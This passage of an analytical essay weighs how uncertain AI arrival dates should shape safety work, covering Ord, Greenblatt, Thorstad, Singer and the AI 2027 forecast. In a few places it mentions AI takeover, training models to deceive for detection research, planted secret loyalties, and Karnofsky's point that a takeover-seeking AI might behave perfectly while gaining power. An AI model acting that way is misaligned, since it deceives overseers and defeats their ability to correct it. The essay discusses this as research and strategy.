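Greenblatt and others expect early arrival to be more dangerous, and many people infer that work aimed at it does more good. This inference depends on how dangerous the scenarios are in absolute terms. Suppose a project improves the odds of avoiding a takeover by the same small percentage whenever AI arrives. If the chance of takeover is *x*, the project lowers it by an amount proportional to

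*x* × (1 − *x*)

which is largest when the outcome is a coin toss. An optimist might put the chance of takeover at 30% if AI arrives early and 5% if it arrives late. The formula gives 0.21 for the early case and about 0.05 for the late one, so the project does more than four times as much good if AI arrives early. A pessimist might put the chances at 95% and 50%. The early case then gives about 0.05 and the late one 0.25, so the project does about five times as much good if AI arrives late, when people still have a reasonable chance of success.

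Optimists and pessimists about alignment agree that early arrival is more dangerous, but even if they also agreed on timelines, they should aim their effort differently. Optimists should concentrate on early arrival, because most of the danger lies there, while pessimists should concentrate on later arrival, where a good outcome may still be possible. People often argue about timelines when they actually disagree about how hard alignment is.

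### Ord's case for slow projects

Ord thinks people who work on transformative AI underrate projects that need five years or more to pay off. He calculates that a book with a five-year lead time keeps 80% of its value on his forecast. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says such a project might lose up to half its value, but that this hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of a quick one.

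On the broad curve, a five-year project has to be about 1.3 times as good as an immediate one to make up for the risk of finishing too late. A ten-year project has to be 1.8 times as good, and a 20-year project about three times. The required advantage is larger if the immediate project would do more good when AI arrives early. For example, if it did three times as much good whenever AI arrived within five years, the five-year project would have to be 1.8 times as good. This is still a fairly modest requirement, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for timelines.

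Slow projects can do so much good because some of them compound. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recalls founding the charity Giving What We Can with MacAskill in 2009, after deciding to give away much of his income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he had no idea what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples are both successes, though. Most new organisations and fields don't grow a thousandfold, and someone choosing a project can't tell in advance which ones will.

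Ord also warns that preparation for late arrival has to suit a different world. By 2035 the United States will have a new president, and a burst bubble may have ruined today's leading AI companies. Export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. Unemployment could be above 10%, which might make slowing AI a popular policy. He therefore advises people to stay open to approaches that wouldn't work today. For example, building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but it might be the most important project if there were ten years left. He also advises people to spend less time following the daily news about which company is ahead.

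### Hedging and betting

Ord still supports hedging against early arrival. By this he means giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because it would come when people are least prepared. The forecaster with a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2029 might devote a quarter of her effort to that possibility. If she devoted all of it, she would be betting on early arrival. Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge far too little. He suspects that AI safety professionals already hedge heavily and may have started to bet on early arrival, although he admits nobody has a full picture of what they work on.

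Fear of looking foolish can bias people against preparing for either early or late arrival. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought it discouraged preparation for early arrival, because it is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on a danger that will probably seem imaginary afterwards. Ord now sees the reverse, with people avoiding slow projects because they imagine how they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. He replies that someone can feel like a "chump" afterwards and still have made the right decision.

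Betting on one arrival date does less harm when different people bet on different dates. Ord wants every plausible date to have somebody preparing for it, but he doesn't think each person has to divide their time among them. Someone with a useful job at an AI company should keep it, and someone with a rare chance to found an institution shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. Todd made a similar point to Qureshi. A senior official can influence policy this year, but a new graduate mostly can't, so the graduate has more reason to build skills for later even if both hold the same forecast.

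### Does preparation for early arrival carry over?

Greenblatt agrees with much of Ord's reasoning but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. He gives early arrival a fairly high probability, and he believes it offers more leverage for reasons besides neglectedness. People can plan more precisely for a world that has barely changed, and they tend to think more practically about near-term events. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

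This asymmetry could be decisive. Suppose early-arrival work keeps 80% of its usefulness if AI comes late, but late-arrival work keeps only 20% if AI comes early. Early-arrival work is then the better choice unless the late scenario has at least four times the weight (probability times leverage). The forecaster at the start of this section gives the late period exactly four times the probability of the early one, so with equal leverage she would have no reason to prefer either kind of work. Without any carry-over, she would choose early-arrival work only if leverage were more than four times as high in the early period.

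How much work aimed at one timeline helps on the other depends on the kind of work. MacAskill and Taylor agree that research aimed at early arrival builds a community that can later turn to other problems. They also list projects that help mainly if AI comes late, such as reaching out to high-school students, supporting candidates for junior political offices, and developing a strong AI safety field in China. People can postpone some of these until it is clearer that AI will be late, though delay harms any that grow slowly.

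Preparing for early arrival can also do harm if AI comes late. Ord worries that companies will give up their principles to please whoever is in office, or that safety researchers will do the same to please whichever company leads. If AI then takes 15 years, different people may hold power and the researchers may have lost the public's trust. Repeated warnings that AI is only a year or two away carry a similar risk. Greenblatt thinks these harms are usually small, which seems right for technical research but less so for political campaigns.

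### When will people make the most important decisions?

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* objects to treating the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline. People have probably already made some of the important decisions about AI. They will make others shortly before or after AI becomes dangerous, and if they survive that period, they will still have to decide how to use AI. Multiplier therefore recommends forecasting when the important decisions will happen and adjusting for leverage.

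Greenblatt endorsed a rough version of such a forecast, with 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. The author then multiplies the earliest period's share by 3 and the latest's by 1/3, because early work is more neglected and easier to target, and leaves the middle periods unchanged. After rescaling to total 100%, the shares are about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the period before 2029 goes from the smallest share to the largest.

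The post applies this to someone who could either start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. With a fixed deadline at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. Weighted by Greenblatt's figures for importance, the work through 2036 is worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 if she starts at once and 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 if she takes the degree first, so the degree is slightly better. With the leverage multipliers, starting at once is worth 90 and the degree is still worth 63.

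The multipliers therefore determine the answer, and they are little more than guesses. The author adapted them from an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey that asked a slightly different question, and concedes they may be totally wrong. The table shows results for some alternative multipliers.

| Multipliers for the four periods | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 | Better choice |
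|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1, 1, 3 | 3% | 15% | 12% | 71% | Degree, by 26% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | Degree, by 5% |
| 1.5, 1, 1, 2/3 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% | Job, by 7% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 (the post's figures) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | Job, by 43% |
| 10, 1, 1, 1/10 | 75% | 13% | 10% | 2% | Job, by a factor of 3 |

The job is the better choice if the earliest multiplier exceeds 1.2, so even a slight belief that early work has more leverage would settle this student's decision. How to divide a whole field's effort is much less certain. The share for the years before 2029 ranges from 3% to 75%, and nobody has good enough evidence to rule out most of that range. MacAskill and Taylor's estimates of the future's value would lower the early multiplier somewhat. With Taylor's figures, it falls from 3 to about 2.3, which reduces the earliest period's share from 44% to 40%, but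 the job is still the better choice.

The method also combines figures for slightly different things. Greenblatt's percentages concern when people will make decisions, while the multipliers are for worlds in which AI arrives early or late. A law passed in 2028 could matter most in a world where AI arrives in 2038. Even so, the author usefully distinguishes degrees from research. If AI doesn't arrive by 2029, the student can still use her degree, whatever the world is like then, whereas a researcher who prepares for AI in the 2040s has to guess what it will be like. The author also thinks the AI safety field's present division of effort is probably not far from the one these figures imply.

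### Is slowing AI the neglected hedge?

Michael Dickens disagrees with Ord's view that the safety community already hedges well against early arrival. He thinks the community puts too much effort into solving alignment and too little into gaining time, even though alignment research is less likely to succeed the sooner AI arrives. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, he extends the criticism to problems that would remain even if AI were aligned. Researchers who study those problems often assume they will have time to finish. He asks them to consider alternatives, including pausing development of the most advanced AI, first building AI assistants of roughly human ability to solve the problems, and steering development so that a later superintelligence is more likely to solve them.

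Gaining time has a great advantage over any single research project because it helps all of them. On the broad curve, a five-year project has a 21% chance of finishing too late. If people postponed every possible arrival date by two years while the project continued, the chance would fall to 10%. Every other five-year project would benefit equally, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Dickens also reviewed 34 areas of AI safety work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, and found that communication and advocacy for implementing policies were neglected. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* likewise argues that extra effort now does more good through advocacy than through research. But AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as their top priority in a February 2026 survey, so this work may not stay neglected for long.

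MacAskill and Taylor's estimates support slowing AI less than they first seem to. In their later scenarios, AI arrives late because it is hard to build, which probably also makes it improve more slowly once it arrives. A pause would postpone AI without making it any harder to build, so progress might still be very fast when development resumed. The estimates also don't show whether a pause is possible or what its downsides would be. They only make it a serious option for people who expect AI soon, many of whom now work on research that, by their own forecasts, they are unlikely to finish in time.

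### Handing unfinished research to AI

Research may still be useful if transformative AI arrives before it is finished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI systems capable of research could continue work that people have only begun. People would then have at least partly understood an idea before asking an AI to develop it, and would rely much less on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The argument applies best to theoretical subjects such as decision theory, which might need decades of human effort before they had any practical use.

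If late work keeps some of its value, the rule from earlier sections undervalues slow projects. One critic of the post thinks short timelines make such research about a tenth as useful. On that estimate, a ten-year project keeps 61% of its full value on the broad curve instead of 57%. The difference is small because the project would probably finish in time. It matters far more to somebody who is sure that AI will arrive in three years, because the project's value then rises from nothing to a tenth of its full value.

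The same critic points out that a tenth may still be less than the researcher could achieve by working on current systems. The critic also suspects that theorists like the argument because it lets them carry on as before, and warns that a mistaken research programme could lead future AI systems in the wrong direction. Some other commenters on the post argue that if AI companies keep most of their computing power for their own research, a theory that their leaders don't respect may never get any. Others expect competition to keep powerful models available to outside researchers, who could then pursue the theory themselves.

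The most serious difficulty is that the AI doing the research might be misaligned. People would then need a way to check its results without trusting it, so a reliable test of whether a proposed solution works may be the most valuable thing to finish early. Researchers who expect to hand over their work to AI could start with that test and leave much of the theory for later.

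## When does a wide range of dates fail to make action urgent?

A researcher who hurries to finish a test for alignment gains nothing if no such test is possible. The rule for estimating the loss from delay gives only a share of a project's value, such as 14%, so the loss is zero if the project has no value. Critics also doubt that vague early dates should be given probabilities, that hurried work does more good than harm, and that reducing the risk matters as much as its advocates think.

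### What if nothing done now would help?

The forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years is enough to justify precautions. One commenter replied that even if the chance were that high, the work would be intractable. In the commenter's view, nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, so researchers end up working on side issues. The commenter added that governments don't know what to regulate, short of banning all AI research, and could never lift such a ban because nobody could do the research needed to show that AI was safe.

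A more careful critic might say that safety work is premature. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that many of its most serious concerns might arise only with near-human-level systems, and that progress would be difficult or impossible without access to such systems. If useful work on a problem can't begin until 2029, someone who starts in 2026 finishes no sooner than someone who starts in 2029. Waiting those three years then does no harm, however likely transformative AI is to arrive early.

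This was a good objection ten years ago, but it is much weaker now that researchers have powerful systems to study. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, listed 39 projects that people could start immediately. They include training models to deceive so that researchers can practise detecting deception, and stopping anyone from planting a secret loyalty in a model during training. He thinks the main change is that people working on such problems can now tell whether they have solved them.

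Researchers who can catch a model they trained to deceive may still miss one that became deceptive on its own. Karnofsky says in the same interview that the best strategy for an AI that wanted to take over might be to behave perfectly and wait while people gave it more and more power. Researchers would then have very little bad behaviour to study.

Such doubts lower the value of preparation, but they rarely reduce it to zero. The measure in earlier sections would prevent 8 million expected deaths if it were ready in time. If it has only a one in ten chance of working, it would prevent 800,000. A three-year delay on the broad curve would then still lead to about 110,000 more expected deaths. Only near-certainty that the work is useless would remove the urgency. Such near-certainty may be justified for a particular project, but it is hard to justify for all 39.

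### Does a wide range express ignorance?

Someone who says that AI will arrive in 3 to 100 years may simply not know when. Two urns, each with 100 balls, illustrate this. The first has 50 red balls and 50 black ones, so the chance of drawing red is 50%. The second has red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would also put its chance of red at 50%, but they have much less reason to, and they may sensibly prefer to bet on the first urn.

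Philosophers and statisticians represent this kind of ignorance with imprecise probabilities, which are ranges instead of single figures. A critic could say that a forecaster can honestly say only that the chance of AI arriving in a given three years is between 1% and 20%. The 14% from the broad curve would then be false precision, because it depends on the curve's exact shape, which nobody has the evidence to determine.

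The critic still needs a way to decide. In the earlier example, a government has a measure that costs 10 units and prevents 100 units of harm if a danger is real, and there is a 50% chance that it is. If the government waits, it is certain to find out if the alarm is false, but a real danger may strike first.

| Chance that a real danger strikes during the wait | Average gain from acting now | Average gain from waiting |
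|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 45 |
| 14% | 40 | 39 |
| 20% | 40 | 36 |

One common rule is to choose the option with the better worst case. Acting now gains 40 at every probability, while waiting could gain as little as 36, so this rule favours acting. Under a more permissive rule, the government may choose any option that is best for at least one probability in the range, so it may either act now or wait. But if the measure costs 40 units, acting gains only 10 and waiting gains at least 24, so both rules favour waiting.

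Ignorance can therefore weaken the claim that people *must* act now to the claim that they *may* do so. To show that the government should wait before taking the cheap measure, the critic needs enough knowledge about AI to argue that the whole range lies below 11%.

The commenter on the forum post put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade far below 1%, arguing that current systems aren't leading towards it. Another commenter answered that even a 25% chance within a century, spread evenly, is 2.5% per decade, and that a fifth of that is still 0.5%. METR's findings on time horizons and on the pace of progress at Anthropic make a figure below 1% very hard to defend now.

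Another complaint in the same discussion is that nobody can test these probabilities. If a decade passes without superintelligence, people who gave it a 2% chance and people who gave it 60% can both say they were right. This is true of any single forecast, but people can score a forecaster's record over many questions, as Todd did for AI progress.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward. The man thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth. The stranger raises the offer until the reward multiplied by that chance is worth more than the wallet. He can always do this because nothing limits what he can promise, so anyone who strictly maximises expected value has to hand over the wallet.

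In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) notes the worry about "fanaticism", which means giving too much weight to small probabilities of astronomical gains. A 10–20% chance of early arrival is far too large to raise this worry.

The chance that one person's work makes the difference is much smaller. If a measure lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and a delay has a 14% chance of making it too late, the delay has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of causing extinction. If a thousand people share the work equally, each person's share of that chance is 1 in 7 million. But each share is small because many people are dividing a large effect, as they do when they vote. The stakes are also fixed at the 8 billion people now alive, so nobody can raise them to make up for a weak case. The argument would start to resemble Pascal's mugging if someone defended a project with a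 one in a trillion chance of success by pointing to a trillion trillion future people.

### Would the same argument make everything urgent?

Another commenter on the forum post asked whether the post's reasoning would also apply to Hinduism. About 1.2 billion people believe in it, including far more professors and scientists than expect AGI soon, and the stakes would be very large if it were true. Other people have spent years researching UFOs and still believe in them. If sincere belief among intelligent people is enough to give a claim a 1% chance of being true, an endless number of causes will count as urgent.

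The reply was that AGI in the near future would break no known law of physics, and that serious organisations are spending vast sums to build it. This distinguishes AI from the supernatural, but not from every other speculative technology. When extinction is at stake, multiplying the probability by the number of deaths rules out very few precautions. Even a 0.1% chance that delay makes the measure in the earlier example useless means 8,000 expected deaths, and a government could not afford to act on a hundred such arguments.

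Urgent action therefore needs a threshold, which should be a minimum probability rather than a minimum size of harm, since anyone can imagine a larger catastrophe. A reasonable threshold seems to be about a 3% chance that the danger arrives in the years when a delay would matter. In the government example, 3% was the lowest chance that justified immediately taking the measure costing 10 units, and only when a false alarm was unlikely to be discovered. A more cautious government might choose 1%, but it would then have to prepare for more false alarms.

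Transformative AI easily passes the test on the broad curve, at 14%. It fails on Davidson's semi-informative priors, which gave 1.6% for three years, and on the forum post's own minimum of 1% over five years, which is only about 0.6% over three. A 0.6% chance is enough to justify research into the danger, which is cheap, but it gives little support to the costlier "precautionary measures" that the post also recommends.

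Following the threshold would have been sensible in 1843. Luigi Menabrea had written that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could carry out "the conceptions of intelligence". His translator, Ada Lovelace, warned readers against exaggerating its powers. ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, didn't arrive until 1945. The post's author thinks that Lovelace and Menabrea should have considered continued rapid progress possible, but been about 99% sure that progress would soon meet an obstacle. A 1% chance that it wouldn't would have been a poor reason to begin preparing for intelligent machines.

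A minimum probability is useful only if people can't reach it just by being enthusiastic. Anthropic concedes that almost everyone who has said they were working on one of history's biggest developments has been wrong, "often laughably so". The 3% minimum should therefore rest on evidence about the technology itself, such as measured trends and predictions from forecasters with good track records. AI has that evidence in 2026, and very few other speculative technologies do.

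People who accept the argument for AI don't apply it to every technology. Karnofsky and Wiblin agreed in their interview that developers should go ahead with most technologies and fix problems as they appear. Besides AI at or above human level, the one clear exception Wiblin named was creating new diseases to study them. But they chose these exceptions because of how much harm the technologies could do, so a separate test of timing is still necessary.

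### What if hurried action makes things worse?

An action can do good in the short term and harm in the long term. Philosophers call the difficulty of knowing which effect will be larger "cluelessness." The problem is harmless in simple cases. Holding a door open may change whom a stranger meets, and so who is alive centuries later, but there is no reason to expect this to be bad rather than good. Decisions about AI are harder because there are specific reasons to expect both good and harm. For example, limiting advanced AI to a few closely watched projects makes it easier to prevent an AI takeover, but may also make it easier for a small group of people to seize power.

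*Call to Vigilance* explains that Karnofsky did not end his 2021 series with a call to action because he was unsure which actions would help. He now has 39 projects to recommend, but he told 80,000 Hours that he is hardly more confident about their long-term effects. Alignment research could give people false confidence, draw effort away from a better approach, or help a tyrant control his AI systems. A safety researcher might do net harm just by annoying the wrong person. Karnofsky thinks the odds that someone's work helps over billions of years are closer to even than 51 to 49. Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested 60 to 40 for the next 20 to 50 years, which Karnofsky found more reasonable.

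These odds make a great difference. Suppose the measure in the earlier example would either prevent 8 million expected deaths or cause as many.

| Odds that it helps | Expected deaths prevented if it is ready in time | Lost to a three-year delay on the broad curve |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 8 million | 1.1 million |
| 60 to 40 | 1.6 million | 220,000 |
| 51 to 49 | 160,000 | 22,000 |
| Even | 0 | 0 |

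AI safety projects aren't independent, which weakens the reply that many projects together are more reliable than one. If 10,000 independent projects each had a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, their total effect would have about a 98% chance of being good. But the people who run AI safety projects share many beliefs and often know one another, so a single mistaken belief could make thousands of projects harmful at once. Karnofsky accepts that doubling all the work on AI safety would probably have better odds than 51 to 49.

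Another reply is that someone who can't tell whether a project would help or harm also can't tell whether postponing it would. Cluelessness can therefore remove the reason to hurry without giving a reason to delay. Since preventing the deaths of people now alive is a goal for the next few decades, Wiblin's 60 to 40 is the more relevant figure.

### Did fear of early AI bring it closer?

Some critics think a shared mistake of this kind has already happened. In a May 2015 email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. According to other emails published by OpenAI, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release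 of any technology that might endanger humanity. By 2023 the two men were rivals, and Hagy (2023) reported in Fortune that both gave the danger of extinction as a reason to build superintelligent AI.

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2021, thought that AI might begin to have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's within a decade. Some dangers and some safety methods appear only in the largest models, so they wanted an organisation that put safety first and could also build such models. In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that building them might speed up dangerous technology, and called this a difficult trade-off. It said it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable. It had also kept the first version of its model, Claude, for safety research in 2022, and released Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

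The forum post *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that the damage came earlier. The post is unbalanced by its own description, but it relies heavily on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. At OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 advanced chips at once, when a project using a few dozen was considered large. He had argued that OpenAI should enlarge its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, which the post interprets as a plan to gain time to make them safe. GPT-3 then drew the attention of researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies, though most of their leaders did not commit large sums until after ChatGPT. The post guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

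Karnofsky thinks many AI developers don't believe in the risks and some may not care, so he rejects the idea that everyone in AI would prefer to slow down if their rivals did. He expects that if everyone who shared his concerns left the industry, progress would slow only slightly and the remaining companies would welcome the change. A safety-minded company at the frontier can invent cheap safeguards for others to copy, try out rules that governments might later impose, and tell the public what advanced models can do. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, a co-founder and the president of the company, so readers should allow for possible bias.

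His reply and the charge concern different years. Leaving a crowded race in 2025 might change little, but joining it in 2019, when hardly anyone else was training models on that scale, may have changed a great deal. The forum post has a stronger case about GPT-3 than about Anthropic today, but nobody knows how soon another company would have done the same as GPT-3's developer.

Speeding up AI is harmful because it leaves everyone else less time to prepare. If every arrival date in the broad distribution moved two years earlier, the chance that a five-year project finishes too late would rise from 21% to 31%, and each such project would lose about an eighth of its expected value. A company that brought AI forward by two years would have to make up for that loss across the whole field, which would be hard to do through its own safety research.

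Uncertainty about dates isn't by itself a reason to build AI. Altman's case for building it also depended on the claim that someone would build it soon anyway, and Anthropic's depended on the claim that safety research requires frontier models. The first claim is especially risky because people who act on it help make it true.

### Does a high risk make reducing it less valuable?

Thorstad disputes how much is at stake. He shows that a higher risk of extinction can make reducing that risk less valuable if it stays high, although most people assume the opposite.

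Suppose that each century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, this equals four centuries. At 0.1%, it is almost a thousand. Surviving the present century is worth *v*/*r*, which includes the value of the century itself. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so its value is

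*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Lowering the risk by a fixed amount, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is instead worth half a century when the risk is 0.2% but only a two-hundredth of a century when the risk is 20%. It is worth less when the risk is high because humanity, if saved from one danger, is more likely to be destroyed by another soon afterwards.

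Thorstad tries several ways to avoid this result. If the value of each century grows with the square of its position in the sequence, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is still worth less than five times the value of the present century. Without that growth, cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

The result is very different if the dangerous period is short and the risk then falls very low, as in Sagan's time of perils. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century. The figures for a single dangerous century come from applying Thorstad's formula to a case he doesn't tabulate.

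| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

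Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety unconvincing. Some people hope that humanity will become more united, and so care more about risks that everyone shares. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people whose safety these countries consider by at most 20. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that richer societies will spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists think it comes from new technology.

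But *High risk, low reward* explicitly sets aside the possibility that matters most here, which is that AI itself will end the dangerous period. Nuclear weapons are dangerous as long as they exist, but much of the danger from AI may come from a single transition, in which people hand over power to systems they don't fully understand. If the transition took decades and went well, AI takeover might never be a serious threat again, which would favour the values in the table's first column.

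A short transition isn't enough to reach the bottom row. The other risks, including war and engineered pandemics, have to fall too. Advanced AI might help people prevent these or cause them, and people would presumably keep building new AI systems that could also be misaligned. If the risk afterwards were still 1% per century, a 10% cut today would be worth two centuries, which is very valuable but not astronomically so.

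Uncertainty about this favours the optimists. Someone who gives the best case in the table a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk, should value a 10% cut at about 20 centuries, nearly all of which comes from the best case. The forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar reply to Thorstad. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity is either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. The essay adds that even a constant risk may be much lower than people assume. At 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and at 0.01%, about 10,000. If the two rates are equally likely, the average expected survival time is 5,500 years.

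Thorstad's objection is still a good one against anyone who simply assumes that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but it is much weaker against the argument from uncertain dates. The 8 million expected deaths in the earlier example are all among people now alive, and Thorstad accepts that benefits to living people might be enough to justify some work on existential risk.

### What about people who suffer now?

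The philosopher Peter Singer responded to Karnofsky's series in a 2021 column for Project Syndicate. Singer granted that people alive today might decide whether billions of stars are ever populated, but warned that this way of thinking can make every problem except extinction look trivial, and can seem to justify almost anything that helps humanity survive. He didn't accuse Karnofsky or anyone else of condoning atrocities, but pointed out that Marx never imagined a government terrorising its people in his name. Singer recommended reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now and in the near future. He thought that helping people escape poverty and get an education was as likely to improve the long-term future as almost anything else, and would be worth doing anyway.

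Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that they take long-term risks seriously, but that extreme positions about superintelligence undermine effective AI governance. They want more attention to accountability instead.

The simplest reply to Singer is that AI takeover would kill or disempower people who are alive today, so preparing for it also serves their interests. But his worry about neglect remains, because money and staff are limited. Poverty is also urgent by the definition in the first section. A three-year delay in distributing malaria nets loses three years of benefits for certain, while a delay in preparing for AI causes a loss only if AI arrives in a particular few years. The better use of a donor's money depends on how much good each achieves per dollar, and a donor can't work that out from a wide range of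 dates.

Karnofsky is less dismissive of other causes than Singer's warning might suggest. He thinks AI is probably the most important problem to work on, but not by several orders of magnitude, because its effects are so uncertain. People in global health mostly agree that they want fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas almost any AI project has opponents who want the opposite outcome. He also says GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, turned out to help AI safety, although some people had told him it was a waste of time for anyone who understood AI.

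Singer's proposal works less well as a complete plan for AI. Schooling from age five to 18 takes 13 years, and the broad curve gives a 53% chance that transformative AI arrives within that time. Education is still worth paying for, but it is a slow way to prepare. Some of the most useful work, such as learning to detect deception in AI models, may also bring few benefits to poor people today. Singer's advice seems better suited to choosing between projects that reduce the risk by similar amounts than to ruling out every project without an immediate benefit.

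### Which premises do the objections attack?

| Objection | Premise or step it attacks | What survives the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing done now would help | People can do useful preparation that takes years | A reason to drop particular projects |
| The range expresses ignorance | The chance of early arrival is not negligible | Some measures become optional |
| Pascal's mugging | People should prepare for less likely outcomes | Nothing, if the chance is 10–20% and the stakes are people now alive |
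| The argument proves too much | The same rule | The need for a minimum probability |
| Hurried action may do harm | Preparation is useful | Most of the objection, especially for long-term effects |
| High risk lowers the value of reducing it | The stakes are very high | Doubt about astronomical stakes |
| People who suffer now lose out | The step from some preparation to giving AI priority | Competition for money and staff |

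None of these objections disputes the claim that the date will not become clear in time, and only the objection from ignorance depends on how wide the range is. Even if everyone agreed on the probability for each year, they would still disagree about whether a given project helps.

The objection that a project might do harm holds up best, and it weakens the case for urgency the most. If a project has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, the expected loss from delaying it is 98% smaller than if it were certain to help. The objection applies most strongly to projects that make AI more powerful or change who controls it. Before hurrying such a project, its supporters should be able to explain why its benefits would outweigh the harm of leaving everyone else less time to prepare.

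## What does acting before the date is known cost, and which measures hold up at any date?

People who call for action before the date is known take two risks. If they name a year and transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, the public may stop listening to them. If governments act on their warnings and AI develops slowly or proves harmless, bad rules may stay in force for years.

### How *AI 2027* got its date

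*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of early transformative AI, tells a detailed story in which AI automates all coding at a leading American company and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The story ends either with the race continuing and people losing control, or with developers slowing down and keeping it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues said their goal was predictive accuracy, but by the time they published, none of them had a median forecast of 2027.

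The year came from Kokotajlo, whose median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024. His median moved to 2028 two months before publication, but 2027 was still his most likely single year. Rewriting the nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of time without changing its implications, so the group kept the date and explained it in a footnote. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, one of the authors, wrote that the date would be annoying to change. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events had roughly a one in five chance of moving at least that quickly.

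The authors also disagreed with one another. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of two authors' median forecasts.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

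Detailed stories tend to place events too early. Someone who expects a project to take six months may still write a step-by-step plan that takes four, because nobody can say which delays will fill the other two. The details also make the whole story unlikely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the authors chose what they thought most likely for the main events but had to invent specifics that were each improbable. They gave the goals that the AI develops in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. A story with only ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has an 11% chance of coming true.

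### What happens when the year passes

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks. In January 2026, after the authors published later dates, several newspapers reported this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprinted Guardian story, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the authors as backpedalling.

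The authors replied that they had never been confident about 2027. They said reporters had compared the old forecast's most likely year with a median, or a model's output, in the new one. Several papers had also attributed results based on Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo, whose own median had moved by only about two and a half years. But the reporters were right about the direction of the change, and the authors conceded that they hadn't made their old medians or their new most likely year very prominent.

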